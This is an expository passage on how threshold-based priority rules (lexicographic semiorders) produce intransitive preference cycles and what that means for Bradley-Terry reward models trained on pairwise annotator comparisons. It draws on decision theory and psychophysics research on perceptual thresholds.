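# Threshold-based priority rules and intransitive preferences in reward model training data

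## How comparisons become a reward, and what transitivity requires

A threshold-based priority rule is a way of choosing between two options that differ in more than one attribute. The person choosing first compares the options on the attribute they care about most. If the difference is large enough, they choose on that attribute alone; if it seems too small to matter, they compare the next attribute. This rule can lead to intransitive preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

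Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Intransitive preferences are a problem for this method because the reward model gives each answer a single number. Numbers always fall in an order, so the scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences.

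### From comparisons to scores

Each comparison in a reward model's training data has a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response an annotator preferred. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 such comparisons collected at NVIDIA. For each prompt, two language models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five annotators then rated the pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, and explained their ratings in a sentence or two. The scale had no step for a tie, but an annotator could reject both responses as invalid.

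Wang and colleagues produced the published label for each pair by averaging the three ratings that agreed best and rounding to the nearest whole number. They counted pairs that rounded to zero as ties and left them out of reward model training. For example, if two annotators find one response slightly better and a third finds the other slightly better, the average is a third of a step, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded.

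Developers differ on whether to allow ties. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF by Lambert, contrasts the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which required annotators to favor one response, with the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, which let visitors declare a tie. According to Lambert, nearly all developers then reduce the ratings to a record of which response was chosen and which was rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some datasets contain rankings of more than two responses. An annotator who ranks four responses in a single list supplies six pairs, which cannot form a cycle because they all come from the same ordering.

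To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to its later formal statement by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The model makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between the scores:

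P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a growing gap pushes it towards 0 or 1. Only the gap matters: adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over the dataset:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

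Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. In both cases, the training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the other down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.27 for a label that favours A and 0.73 for one that favours B. When 73 of every 100 labels favour A, the pushes in the two directions cancel and the gap stays at 1. The score gap therefore reflects how often annotators prefer one response, not necessarily how much better they think it is.

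In a chess league, each player's score can be estimated from many games, but a response in reward modelling data rarely has many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, whereas a typical response in a reward modelling dataset appears in just one. Instead of estimating a separate score for each response, developers therefore take a language model, replace its output with a small layer that produces one number, and train the whole network with the loss above. Lambert sets out this procedure step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The trained network can score responses that nobody has compared. This approach is still in use, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies the same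 loss to real human preference data.

Sun and colleagues describe the usual reading of the formula, in which the probability comes from variation among annotators. Each response has a true value, and each annotator judges that value with a personal bias, preferring A to B exactly when A's biased value is higher. If the difference between an annotator's biases for A and B follows a logistic distribution across randomly drawn annotators, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. On this reading, each annotator ranks responses by their own scores, so annotators can disagree with one another, but no single annotator's preferences can form a cycle.

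### Transitivity, with and without chance

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A cycle violates transitivity. The smallest cycle is the cyclic triad, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Most tests of transitivity use forced choice, in which the judge must pick one of two items and cannot declare a tie. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this imposes more on the data than transitivity. A rational person can be indifferent between two options, but forced choice still records a strict preference. This matters most when the options differ only slightly. A just noticeable difference is the smallest difference in a stimulus that a person detects at a set rate, for example 75% of the time. When two items differ by much less than that, a forced choice between them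 is close to a coin toss.

Three items make three pairs, so forced choices between them can come out in eight ways. Six of these are transitive (see the companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, 2010), and the other two are cycles. Someone who has no preferences and guesses on every pair will therefore produce a cyclic triad one time in four.

People who face the same pair twice do not always answer alike, so researchers restate transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 50% of the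 time under the weak condition and at least 70% under the strong one.

The Bradley-Terry model implies both, and the proof takes three lines:

1. If P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then r(A) − r(B) and r(B) − r(C) are both at least 0.
2. r(A) − r(C) is the sum of those two differences, so it is at least as large as either of them.
3. The logistic function never falls as the gap grows, so P(A over C) is at least as large as P(A over B) and P(B over C), and hence at least 1/2.

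The model fixes the rate for A against C exactly, because odds multiply along the chain. A 60% preference is odds of 1.5 to 1 and a 70% preference is odds of 2.33 to 1, so the odds for A against C are 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%. Any other long-run rate contradicts the model, even one that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

Data can depart from it mildly or badly. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time, the weak condition holds and the strong one fails. The order of the three items is still clear, and a reward model can get it right even if it gets the margins wrong. Toyoda (2026) simulates a worse case in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 40% of the time. Even the weak condition fails, and any set of scores must put at least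 one pair in the wrong order.

More data would not help, because the Bradley-Terry model has too few parameters. With n items there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have any win rate, but the model has only n−1 adjustable parameters, as Fang and colleagues explain. For ten responses to one prompt, the model has 9 parameters to describe 45 win rates.

### Three sources of a cycle

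Suppose a dataset shows A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The cycle may come from random error, from combining the choices of people who each have a transitive ranking, or from the rule a single person uses to decide. A threshold rule is an explanation of the third kind, but the other two also need to be considered whenever a cycle appears.

Random error is the simplest explanation for cycles. Suppose an annotator ranks A above B above C but picks the wrong response with probability e, independently in each comparison. A cycle appears if the annotator errs only on A against C, or errs on both of the other pairs but not on A against C. The probabilities of these two cases add up to e(1−e). An error rate of 10% gives a cycle in 9% of triads, a rate of 20% gives 16%, and pure guessing gives the 25% found above. Careful people with ordinary rankings should therefore produce a modest number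 of cycles. Repeating the comparisons exposes this kind of cycle. As long as the annotator is right more often than wrong on each pair, the majority of many answers will recover the true order, and weak stochastic transitivity will hold.

Error can be too convenient an explanation for cycles, though. Regenwetter and colleagues observe that one analysis that attributed all cycles to error needed estimated error rates above 25%, and they find a theory unsatisfying if it must allow for people being wrong nearly half the time.

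Pooling can produce a cycle with no errors whatever. The standard example goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Three voters rank three options:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and together the majorities form a cycle, although every voter has a strict ranking. Annotators could produce the same kind of cycle if one cared most about accuracy, another about clarity and another about brevity. Repetition would not remove it, because if each voter answered a thousand times, the majority option in each pair would still win two thirds of the comparisons.

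One person whose preferences change can produce the same cycle as three voters. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, and the three meeting places rank differently by distance from each building. Over the weeks, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though on any given day she simply ranks the places by distance, which is transitive. An annotator whose priorities shift between sessions would produce the same pattern.

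Pooling cannot explain every set of choice rates. Everyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, so if every choice comes from some transitive ranking, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) cannot exceed 1. This condition is known as the triangle inequality. The academic's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. The earlier rates of 90%, 90% and 70% give 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can account for them, even though they contain no majority cycle. Error could account for them if the annotator slips 10% of the time on each of the first two comparisons and 30% of the time on the last.

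That leaves the decision rule. For example, an annotator might put correctness first and clarity second when comparing three explanations of how vaccines work. Response A has no mistakes but is hard to follow. Response B has one trivial slip and is easier to read. Response C has two trivial slips and is the easiest to read. The annotator treats a difference of one slip as too small to matter, but a difference of two as a real difference in correctness.

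A and B are effectively equal in correctness, so the annotator judges them on clarity and chooses B over A. For the same reason, the annotator chooses C over B. But A and C differ by two slips, so the annotator judges them on correctness and chooses A over C.

These choices come from a single annotator who made no mistakes and kept the same priorities throughout, and each choice is easy to defend on its own. If the annotator applies the rule without lapses, C beats B every time, B beats A every time, and C never beats A. The sum in the triangle inequality is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, its largest possible value. No mixture of rankings can produce this result, and neither can error around a fixed ranking if the annotator is right more often than wrong. A reward model that fit all three labels would need r(C) above r(B), r(B) above r(A), and r(A) above r(C).

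## When a threshold rule produces cycles: the logic

The annotator who compared three explanations of vaccines ignored a difference of one slip but counted a difference of two. A threshold like this cannot cause a cycle when the annotator looks at only one attribute. Cycles become possible when a second attribute decides the comparisons where the difference on the first is below the threshold, but only for some sets of responses.

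### One attribute with a threshold

Theories of preference usually assume that indifference is transitive, so someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956) dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. In his example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser’s Preference Logic*, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first cup to the last.

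Luce used the term semiorder for preferences with this structure. The modern definition, which Manzini and Mariotti (2012) give in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, assigns each item x a value f(x) and sets a fixed threshold e, which is zero or more:

x beats y exactly when f(x) > f(y) + e

If neither item beats the other, their values differ by e or less and the judge is indifferent between them.

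Strict preferences in a semiorder are transitive. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. Then f(x) is more than e above f(y), and f(y) is more than e above f(z), so f(x) is more than 2e above f(z), and x beats z. The same addition works along a chain of any length, so strict preferences cannot form a cycle. Indifference is not transitive, because two differences of 0.8e are each below the threshold but can add up to 1.6e, which is above it.

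It is possible to recognise a semiorder from the choices alone, without knowing the values. Suzuki gives three conditions, due to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes:

1. No item beats itself.
2. If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
3. If w beats x and x beats y, then any further item z either loses to w or beats y.

The third condition holds because w and y are more than 2e apart, so z cannot be within e of both. Scott and Suppes also proved the converse, that for any choices on a finite set that meet all three conditions, some assignment of values with a single constant threshold reproduces them. Luce's own theory let the just noticeable difference vary with the level of utility.

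Under forced choice, even a single attribute can produce a cycle in the recorded preferences. Suppose an annotator looks only at correctness, and A, B and C contain zero, one and two slips. The annotator always chooses A over C but chooses at random, with equal odds, in the other two pairs. One time in four, the annotator will choose B over A and C over B, completing a cycle.

This cycle comes from chance, but the choice rates are a borderline case for the tests in the previous section. They violate weak stochastic transitivity because C beats B half the time and B beats A half the time, but C never beats A. The violation disappears if the annotator favours the better response even slightly on the close pairs. The rates satisfy the triangle inequality with or without that slight preference.

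### Adding a second attribute

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a judge who uses a second attribute to settle the comparisons that the first leaves open. He named the rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the judge takes the attributes in a fixed order, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. To compare two options, the judge proceeds as follows:

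1. If the options differ by more than e on the first attribute, choose the one that is higher on it.
2. Otherwise, choose the one that is higher on the second attribute.

Tversky's example has three job applicants, with scores in multiples of the threshold:

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2e | 6e |
| Y | 3e | 4e |
| Z | 4e | 2e |

X and Y differ in intelligence by exactly e, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer compares their experience and chooses X. Y and Z also differ by e, so the employer again compares experience and chooses Y. X and Z differ by 2e, which exceeds the threshold, so the employer chooses Z, who is more intelligent. The employer therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

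The employer in Tversky's example has a good reason to use a threshold. The employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are not perfectly reliable, and so ignores differences of up to three IQ points. Tversky credits essentially the same example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes.

The rule extends to any number of attributes. In Manzini and Mariotti's formal version, the first attribute on which the options differ by more than the threshold settles the choice, however much they differ on later attributes. A single threshold is enough because rescaling the attributes can make their thresholds equal. If no difference exceeds the threshold, the rule leaves the choice undecided. Tversky's two-attribute rule has no threshold on the last attribute, so it leaves the choice undecided only when the options tie exactly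 on that attribute.

Setting the threshold to zero removes the cycles. The judge then decides on the first attribute whenever the two options differ on it, and moves to the next only after an exact tie. If x beats y and y beats z under this rule, then on the first attribute where the three options are not all equal, x is at least as high as y and y is at least as high as z, with at least one of them strictly higher. So x is higher than z on that attribute and beats it.

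With a positive threshold, this argument fails because effective ties are no longer transitive. X ties with Y on intelligence, and Y ties with Z, but X does not tie with Z. In general, applying attributes in order of priority produces a consistent ranking if each attribute ranks the options with transitive ties, but may not if the attributes are semiorders (Pirlot and Vincke, 1992).

An annotator can therefore ignore small differences without risking cycles, provided that the ties are transitive. For example, the annotator could grade each response as "no errors", "minor errors" or "major errors", and compare clarity only when two responses have the same grade. Two responses that share a grade with a third also share a grade with each other, so this procedure cannot produce a cycle. Its drawback is that two nearly identical responses can fall on opposite sides of a boundary between grades,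 and then the tiny difference between them decides the comparison.

### When three responses form a cycle

For two attributes, it is possible to say exactly when a cyclic triad occurs. Take three responses and call them Low, Middle and High according to their values on the first attribute. Suppose that the threshold applies only to the first attribute and that there are no exact ties on the second. There are four cases:

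| Low and Middle | Middle and High | Low and High | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within threshold | Within threshold | Within threshold | The second attribute decides every pair, so there is no cycle |
| Beyond threshold | Beyond threshold | Beyond threshold | The first attribute decides every pair, so there is no cycle |
| One of these pairs within threshold | The other beyond it | Beyond threshold | One response wins or loses both its comparisons, so there is no cycle |
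| Within threshold | Within threshold | Beyond threshold | A cycle is possible |

In the last case, High beats Low on the first attribute. To complete a cycle, Low must beat Middle and Middle must beat High, and the second attribute decides both of those pairs. Writing a for the first attribute and b for the second, the full condition is:

- a(Middle) − a(Low) ≤ e
- a(High) − a(Middle) ≤ e
- a(High) − a(Low) > e
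- b(Low) > b(Middle) > b(High)

The rule produces a cycle when neighbouring options on the first attribute differ by no more than the threshold e, the two extremes differ by more than e, and the second attribute ranks the options in the opposite order. The cycle can run in only one direction, with Low beating Middle, Middle beating High, and High beating Low. The reverse cycle would need Low to beat High, which the rule forbids when they are more than e apart. An annotator who guesses produces cycles in both directions equally often.

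The size of the threshold matters as much as its existence. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, illustrate this with five gambles, each of which pays either a prize or nothing. The prizes are $100, $96, $92, $88 and $84, and the chances of winning them are 50%, 54%, 58%, 62% and 66%. The judge compares the chances first, and turns to the prizes only if the chances differ by less than the threshold. The table gives the result for every possible threshold, with this reference's own count of the cyclic triads among the ten sets of three gambles:

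| Threshold, in percentage points | Preferences | Cyclic triads out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | Transitive, best chance first | 0 |
| Above 4, up to 8 | Intransitive | 3 |
| Above 8, up to 12 | Intransitive | 5 |
| Above 12, up to 16 | Intransitive | 3 |
| Above 16 | Transitive, largest prize first | 0 |

Judges with very low and very high thresholds both rank the gambles consistently, but in opposite orders. Cycles appear only when the threshold falls within the range of differences between the gambles. Choices among five options can contain at most five cyclic triads. Tversky gives the largest possible share of cyclic triads among k options as (k+1)/(4(k−2)), which is exact for odd k and equals one half when k is five.

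A threshold rule can also produce longer cycles. Tversky describes a buyer who plans to get the simplest model of a car for $2,089. The buyer adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47, power brakes for $64 and other accessories, because each increase seems negligible next to the price of the car. When the price reaches $2,593, the buyer realises that the accessories are not worth $504 and prefers the simplest model after all.

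The condition for three responses also covers longer cycles, provided the judge has a preference between every pair. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cyclic triad, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to three responses, so a full set of comparisons with no cyclic triads has no cycles.

### Softer rules and more attributes

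The threshold rule is abrupt. A difference just below the threshold has no effect, while one just above it overrides everything else. Tversky showed that cycles do not depend on this abruptness. In his additive difference model, the judge takes the difference between two options on each attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results:

x beats y exactly when φ₁(a(x) − a(y)) + φ₂(b(x) − b(y)) > 0

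Each function φ increases with the size of the difference, and swapping the two options reverses its sign. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which φ₁ is zero for every difference up to the threshold.

A smooth rule can produce a cycle. Suppose the employer cubes differences in intelligence and leaves differences in experience as they are, measuring both in units of e. X is 1 behind Y in intelligence and 2 ahead in experience. The cube of 1 is 1, which is less than 2, so X wins. Y differs from Z by the same amounts, so Y beats Z. Z is 2 ahead of X in intelligence and 4 behind in experience. The cube of 2 is 8, which is more than 4, so Z wins. The preferences form a cycle even though the employer counted every difference in both attributes.

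Tversky proved how narrow the conditions for transitivity are in this model:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of units.
- With three or more attributes, they are transitive only if every function is a straight line through zero.

When the functions are straight lines, the judge adds up a total score for each option, as a reward model assumes. With two attributes, functions that match after a change of units also amount to comparing totals, because the judge discounts small differences in both attributes the same way and the larger rescaled difference always determines the choice. With three or more attributes, any curvature creates a cycle somewhere among the possible options, although a particular dataset may not include the options that reveal it.

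Adding attributes also makes the threshold rule more flexible. Tversky thought the rule was too restrictive for many situations, because a large advantage on a later attribute can never make up for a decisive difference on an earlier one. But Manzini and Mariotti found that, with enough attributes, the rule can reproduce any pattern of choices between pairs.

The construction gives each response its own attribute. On response A's attribute, A scores 1, every response that A beats scores −1, and all the others score 0. With a threshold of 1, only a difference of 2 is decisive, so A's attribute settles only the comparisons that A wins. The other attributes settle the remaining comparisons in the same way, so a hundred responses need at most a hundred attributes.

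These attributes are artificial, and no annotator would think in terms of them, but they show that a cycle alone is weak evidence for a threshold rule. To test the rule, a researcher has to specify the attributes in advance.

Once the attributes are fixed, a threshold rule can be tested even on preferences without cycles. Birnbaum and Bahra point out that, under such a rule, an attribute on which two options are equal can never affect the choice between them. Suppose an annotator following the rule judges correctness, clarity and brevity. If they prefer a long, clear response to a short, confusing one when both are free of errors, they must also prefer it when both contain three errors. If the preference reliably changes, the annotator is not applying a threshold rule to those attributes, whatever the thresholds or the order of priority.

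### How common the cycles should be

The condition for a cyclic triad can be used to estimate how many cycles a threshold rule should produce among responses that were not chosen to produce them. The estimates below are this reference's own calculation. They assume that responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on the first attribute, and that a difference on that attribute must exceed t to count, where t is at most 1/2. They also assume that the second attribute has no threshold and that the annotator makes no mistakes.

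Pick three responses at random and sort them by the first attribute. Let g be the gap between Low and Middle, and h the gap between Middle and High. Low can then lie anywhere in a stretch of length 1 − g − h, and there are six orders in which the three responses could have come up, so the joint density of the gaps is 6(1 − g − h). The rest takes three steps:

1. Integrating over all gaps with g and h both at most t gives the chance that both pairs of neighbours lie within the threshold: 6t² − 6t³.
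2. Integrating over all gaps with g + h at most t gives the chance that Low and High also lie within the threshold: 3t² − 2t³.
3. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves the chance that both pairs of neighbours lie within the threshold and the extremes lie beyond it: 3t² − 4t³.

A triad that meets the gap condition is a cycle only if the order of the three responses on the second attribute is the exact reverse of their order on the first. If the two attributes are independent, all six possible orders on the second are equally likely, so one sixth of these triads are cycles. All of them are cycles if the attributes are perfectly opposed, so that a response that is higher on one is always lower on the other, and none are if the attributes agree perfectly.

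| Threshold t | Cycles if attributes agree | Cycles if independent | Cycles if opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| 0.29 (one standard deviation) | 0% | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4.2% | 25% |

Cycles are most common at t = 1/2. Above that, they become rarer because more triads lie entirely within the threshold, and they vanish when t reaches 1.

Threshold rules rarely produce cycles when the attributes are independent. The cycle rate peaks at 1/24, or 4.2%, which is less than half the 9% that an annotator with a fixed ranking produces by making random mistakes in 10% of comparisons. A dataset could therefore contain many labels from a threshold rule without showing an unusual number of cycles.

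At the other extreme, the 25% rate for opposed attributes equals that of an annotator who tosses a coin for every pair. It is also close to the maximum for any pattern of choices in a large dataset. Tversky's formula gives a maximum of 50% for five options and about 26% for 101, approaching 25% as the number of options grows. He credits the psychologist H. William Morrison with the resulting warning that, with many options, the share of cyclic triads can hardly distinguish a maximally intransitive person from one who chooses at random. The direction of the cycles can distinguish them, because a threshold rule produces cycles in only one direction.

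Real attributes will usually fall somewhere between these cases. If some language models write responses that are both more correct and clearer than other models' responses, correctness and clarity will tend to rise together, and cycles will be rarer than under independence. Completeness and brevity tend to conflict, so an annotator who puts one first and the other second should produce more cycles.

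The spacing of responses on the first attribute can matter just as much. Suppose an annotator counts errors and ignores a difference of one. A cycle then requires three responses with consecutive error counts, such as zero, one and two. If counts from zero to four are equally common, 14.4% of random triads meet this requirement, and 2.4% are cycles when clarity is independent of correctness. If 80% of responses have no errors, 15% have one and 5% have two, the figures fall to 3.6% and 0.6%, although the annotator applies the same rule.

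A threshold rule thus makes cycles possible and determines their direction, but the number of cycles depends on which responses are compared. Tversky designed the options in his experiments so that neighbours differed only slightly on the first attribute, those at the two ends differed a lot, and options that were better on the first attribute were worse on the others. Three options that fit this pattern always produce a cycle, but responses sampled from language models fit it only by chance.

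## What perception research says about thresholds

So far, we have assumed that judges apply a threshold. Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, have been testing a similar assumption about the senses since the nineteenth century. Most of them now reject the idea of a sharp limit below which people perceive nothing. A threshold rule can still apply without such a limit, but it then produces less regular cycles.

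### Measuring a just noticeable difference

To measure a just noticeable difference (JND) for weight, an experimenter gives a person two weights and asks which is heavier. One always weighs 100 g, and the other is heavier by an amount that varies from trial to trial. The person is right about half the time when the difference is tiny and nearly always right when it is large. The experimenter plots the share of right answers against the difference, and the JND is the difference at which the curve crosses a chosen level, often 75%.

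The detection level that defines a just noticeable difference (JND) is a convention. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026), a work on judging compressed images, gives the common definition of one JND as the distortion that observers have a 50% chance of perceiving. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) equates this with 75% correct answers in forced choice. The two figures match if observers notice the difference half the time and guess otherwise, since half of their guesses will be correct. But this calculation depends on treating every difference as either noticed or not, which is the point in dispute.

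Weber's law states that the JND is a roughly constant fraction of the stimulus:

JND / size of the stimulus = k

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction, k, of the starting amount. If a person needs an extra 2 g to tell a weight from 100 g, k is 0.02, and the same person needs an extra 20 g to tell a weight from 1 kg. The law holds for many senses over a wide range, but not near the limits of perception.

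### Sharp thresholds and noisy perception

If there is a sharp threshold, people comparing two stimuli that differ by less than the threshold can only guess, and will be right half the time. Peirce and Jastrow tested this on themselves in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). A scale carrying a kilogram pressed on the subject's fingertip. The operator either added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse, and a shuffled pack of cards determined the order. The subject said which had happened and rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

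| Subject | Added weights | Judgments with zero confidence | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30 and 60 g | 706 of 1,125 | 62% |
| Jastrow | 15, 30 and 60 g | 1,123 of 1,975 | 70% |
| Jastrow | 5, 10 and 20 g | 1,560 of 1,675 | 67% |

By chance alone, the share of right answers in 706 guesses would rarely differ from 50% by more than four points. The table pools different weights, and the heavier ones might have exceeded a sharp threshold. But Peirce and Jastrow also counted the errors for each weight separately, and the counts followed the smooth curve expected from random error. They concluded that there was no threshold.

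Evidence from much smaller differences supports the same conclusion. *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law* (Sanford and Halberda, 2023) describes an experiment in which people briefly saw two groups of dots and judged which had more. Earlier work had put the limit of this ability at about 8 dots against 9, which under Weber's law is as hard as 48 against 54. With 50 dots against 51, people were still right 51.3% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from guessing, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 11,600 judgments, so smaller studies could easily have mistaken it for chance.

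The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the smooth view a mathematical form in 1927, in his law of comparative judgment. Each stimulus produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever stimulus feels stronger at the time. In the simplest version, Case V, the sensations vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same spread σ. If s(A) is the average sensation from A, then:

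P(A over B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Replacing it with the logistic function gives the Bradley-Terry model, which therefore has no threshold either. The table compares the three models. For the two smooth ones, one JND is the difference that gives a 75% choice probability.

| Difference, in JNDs | Sharp threshold at one JND | Thurstone, Case V | Bradley-Terry |
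|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 53% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 96% |

In signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, random activity in the nervous system can cause a sensation even without a stimulus. In a 1961 test, Swets, Tanner and Birdsall asked observers which of four time intervals contained a faint target, and then asked for a second choice. If there were a sharp threshold, an observer whose first answer was wrong would have perceived nothing and would have to guess again. Second choices would then be right one time in three, but they were right more often.

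Some researchers still defend threshold models, notably in the study of recognition memory. Sanford and Halberda reject a threshold in performance but leave open whether there is one in conscious awareness. People may feel they are guessing even when their answers are better than chance, as Peirce did in 63% of his trials.

Peirce had to answer the question about weight even when he was unsure, but an annotator who is unsure which response is more correct can choose the clearer one instead. A threshold rule therefore only requires the judge to set aside differences that feel doubtful or unimportant. Tversky thought the rule was especially appealing when people have trouble telling options apart on the main attribute.

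### What each view predicts for pairwise labels

With a sharp threshold, three responses that meet the earlier condition always form the same cycle: Low beats Middle, Middle beats High, and High beats Low. The responses are again named by their order on the first attribute.

Smooth discrimination gives a different result. Suppose the annotator judges the three responses on only one attribute, and adjacent responses are half a JND apart on it. Under Case V, High beats Middle 63% of the time, Middle beats Low 63% of the time, and High beats Low 75% of the time. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so with enough labels the majority preferences match the true order.

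With one label per pair, the same annotator produces a cyclic triad about 20% of the time, but the two directions of the cycle are almost equally common. Under the Bradley-Terry model they are exactly equally common. If High beats Middle with probability p, Middle beats Low with probability q, and High beats Low with probability r, then the two cycles have probabilities pq(1 − r) and (1 − p)(1 − q)r. These are equal because, under the model, the odds that High beats Low are the product of the other two odds.

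Adding a switch to the second attribute brings back the cycle. Suppose the annotator perceives the difference on the first attribute with normally distributed noise, chooses the higher response if its perceived advantage exceeds e, and otherwise usually turns to the second attribute. The second attribute ranks the responses in the opposite order, and the annotator reads it without error. The lower response therefore wins whenever the perceived advantage of the higher one is e or less, including when the annotator gets the direction wrong. For a true difference d and noise with standard deviation s:

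P(lower response wins) = Φ((e − d) / s)

If neighbours are a distance g apart, Low beats Middle and Middle beats High more than half the time when the threshold e is larger than g. High beats Low more than half the time when e is smaller than 2g. A threshold between g and 2g therefore gives a majority cycle, however large the noise is. In the table, the threshold is halfway between these limits, at 1.5g, which makes all three majorities equal.

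| Gap between neighbours, in JNDs | Each majority in the cycle | Three single labels form this cycle | Three single labels form the reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 42% | 2% |
| 4 | 91% | 76% | 0.1% |

The weaker cycles are also harder to attribute to a threshold. If each majority in the cycle is p, the sum in the triangle inequality is 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only when p is above two thirds. With a gap of one JND the sum is 0.90, so a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the same rates. With a gap of two JNDs the sum is 1.25, and no such mixture could. An annotator who judged only the first attribute would get a difference of two JNDs right 91% of the time, so the clearest threshold cycles come from differences that annotators can usually see but choose to disregard.

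Weber's law complicates the search for such cycles, because it implies that the threshold grows with the level of the attribute. For example, suppose an annotator prefers the shorter of two responses, but judges on clarity when their lengths differ by less than 20%. In each of the three sets below, successive responses differ in length by 150 words.

| Lengths, in words | Differences between neighbours | Difference between extremes | Result |
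|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 450, 600 | 50% and 33% | 100% | Length decides every pair, so there is no cycle |
| 1,000, 1,150, 1,300 | 15% and 13% | 30% | A cycle is possible |
| 3,000, 3,150, 3,300 | 5% and 5% | 10% | Clarity decides every pair, so there is no cycle |

A researcher who assumed the threshold was a fixed number of words would misread these choices. If the threshold is a constant ratio, taking logarithms of the word counts turns equal ratios into equal differences, so the earlier condition for a cycle applies again. Tversky noted that his threshold was a subjective difference that might vary along the scale, although he estimated only one value for each person.

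### Cycles in judgments of number and pitch

One of two perceptual studies that Tversky cites as finding intransitive judgments is Morrison's unpublished 1962 doctoral thesis. Tversky says it found "some evidence" of predictable intransitivity in judgments of which of two collections has more items. He gives no figures and does not attribute the result to a threshold, so it is weak support for the rule.

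An unusual form of noise on a single attribute can also produce a cycle. In *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, Morrison (1963) examined 42 models that represent each stimulus by a probability distribution on one dimension but relax the assumptions of Case V. Most allow violations of some form of stochastic transitivity.

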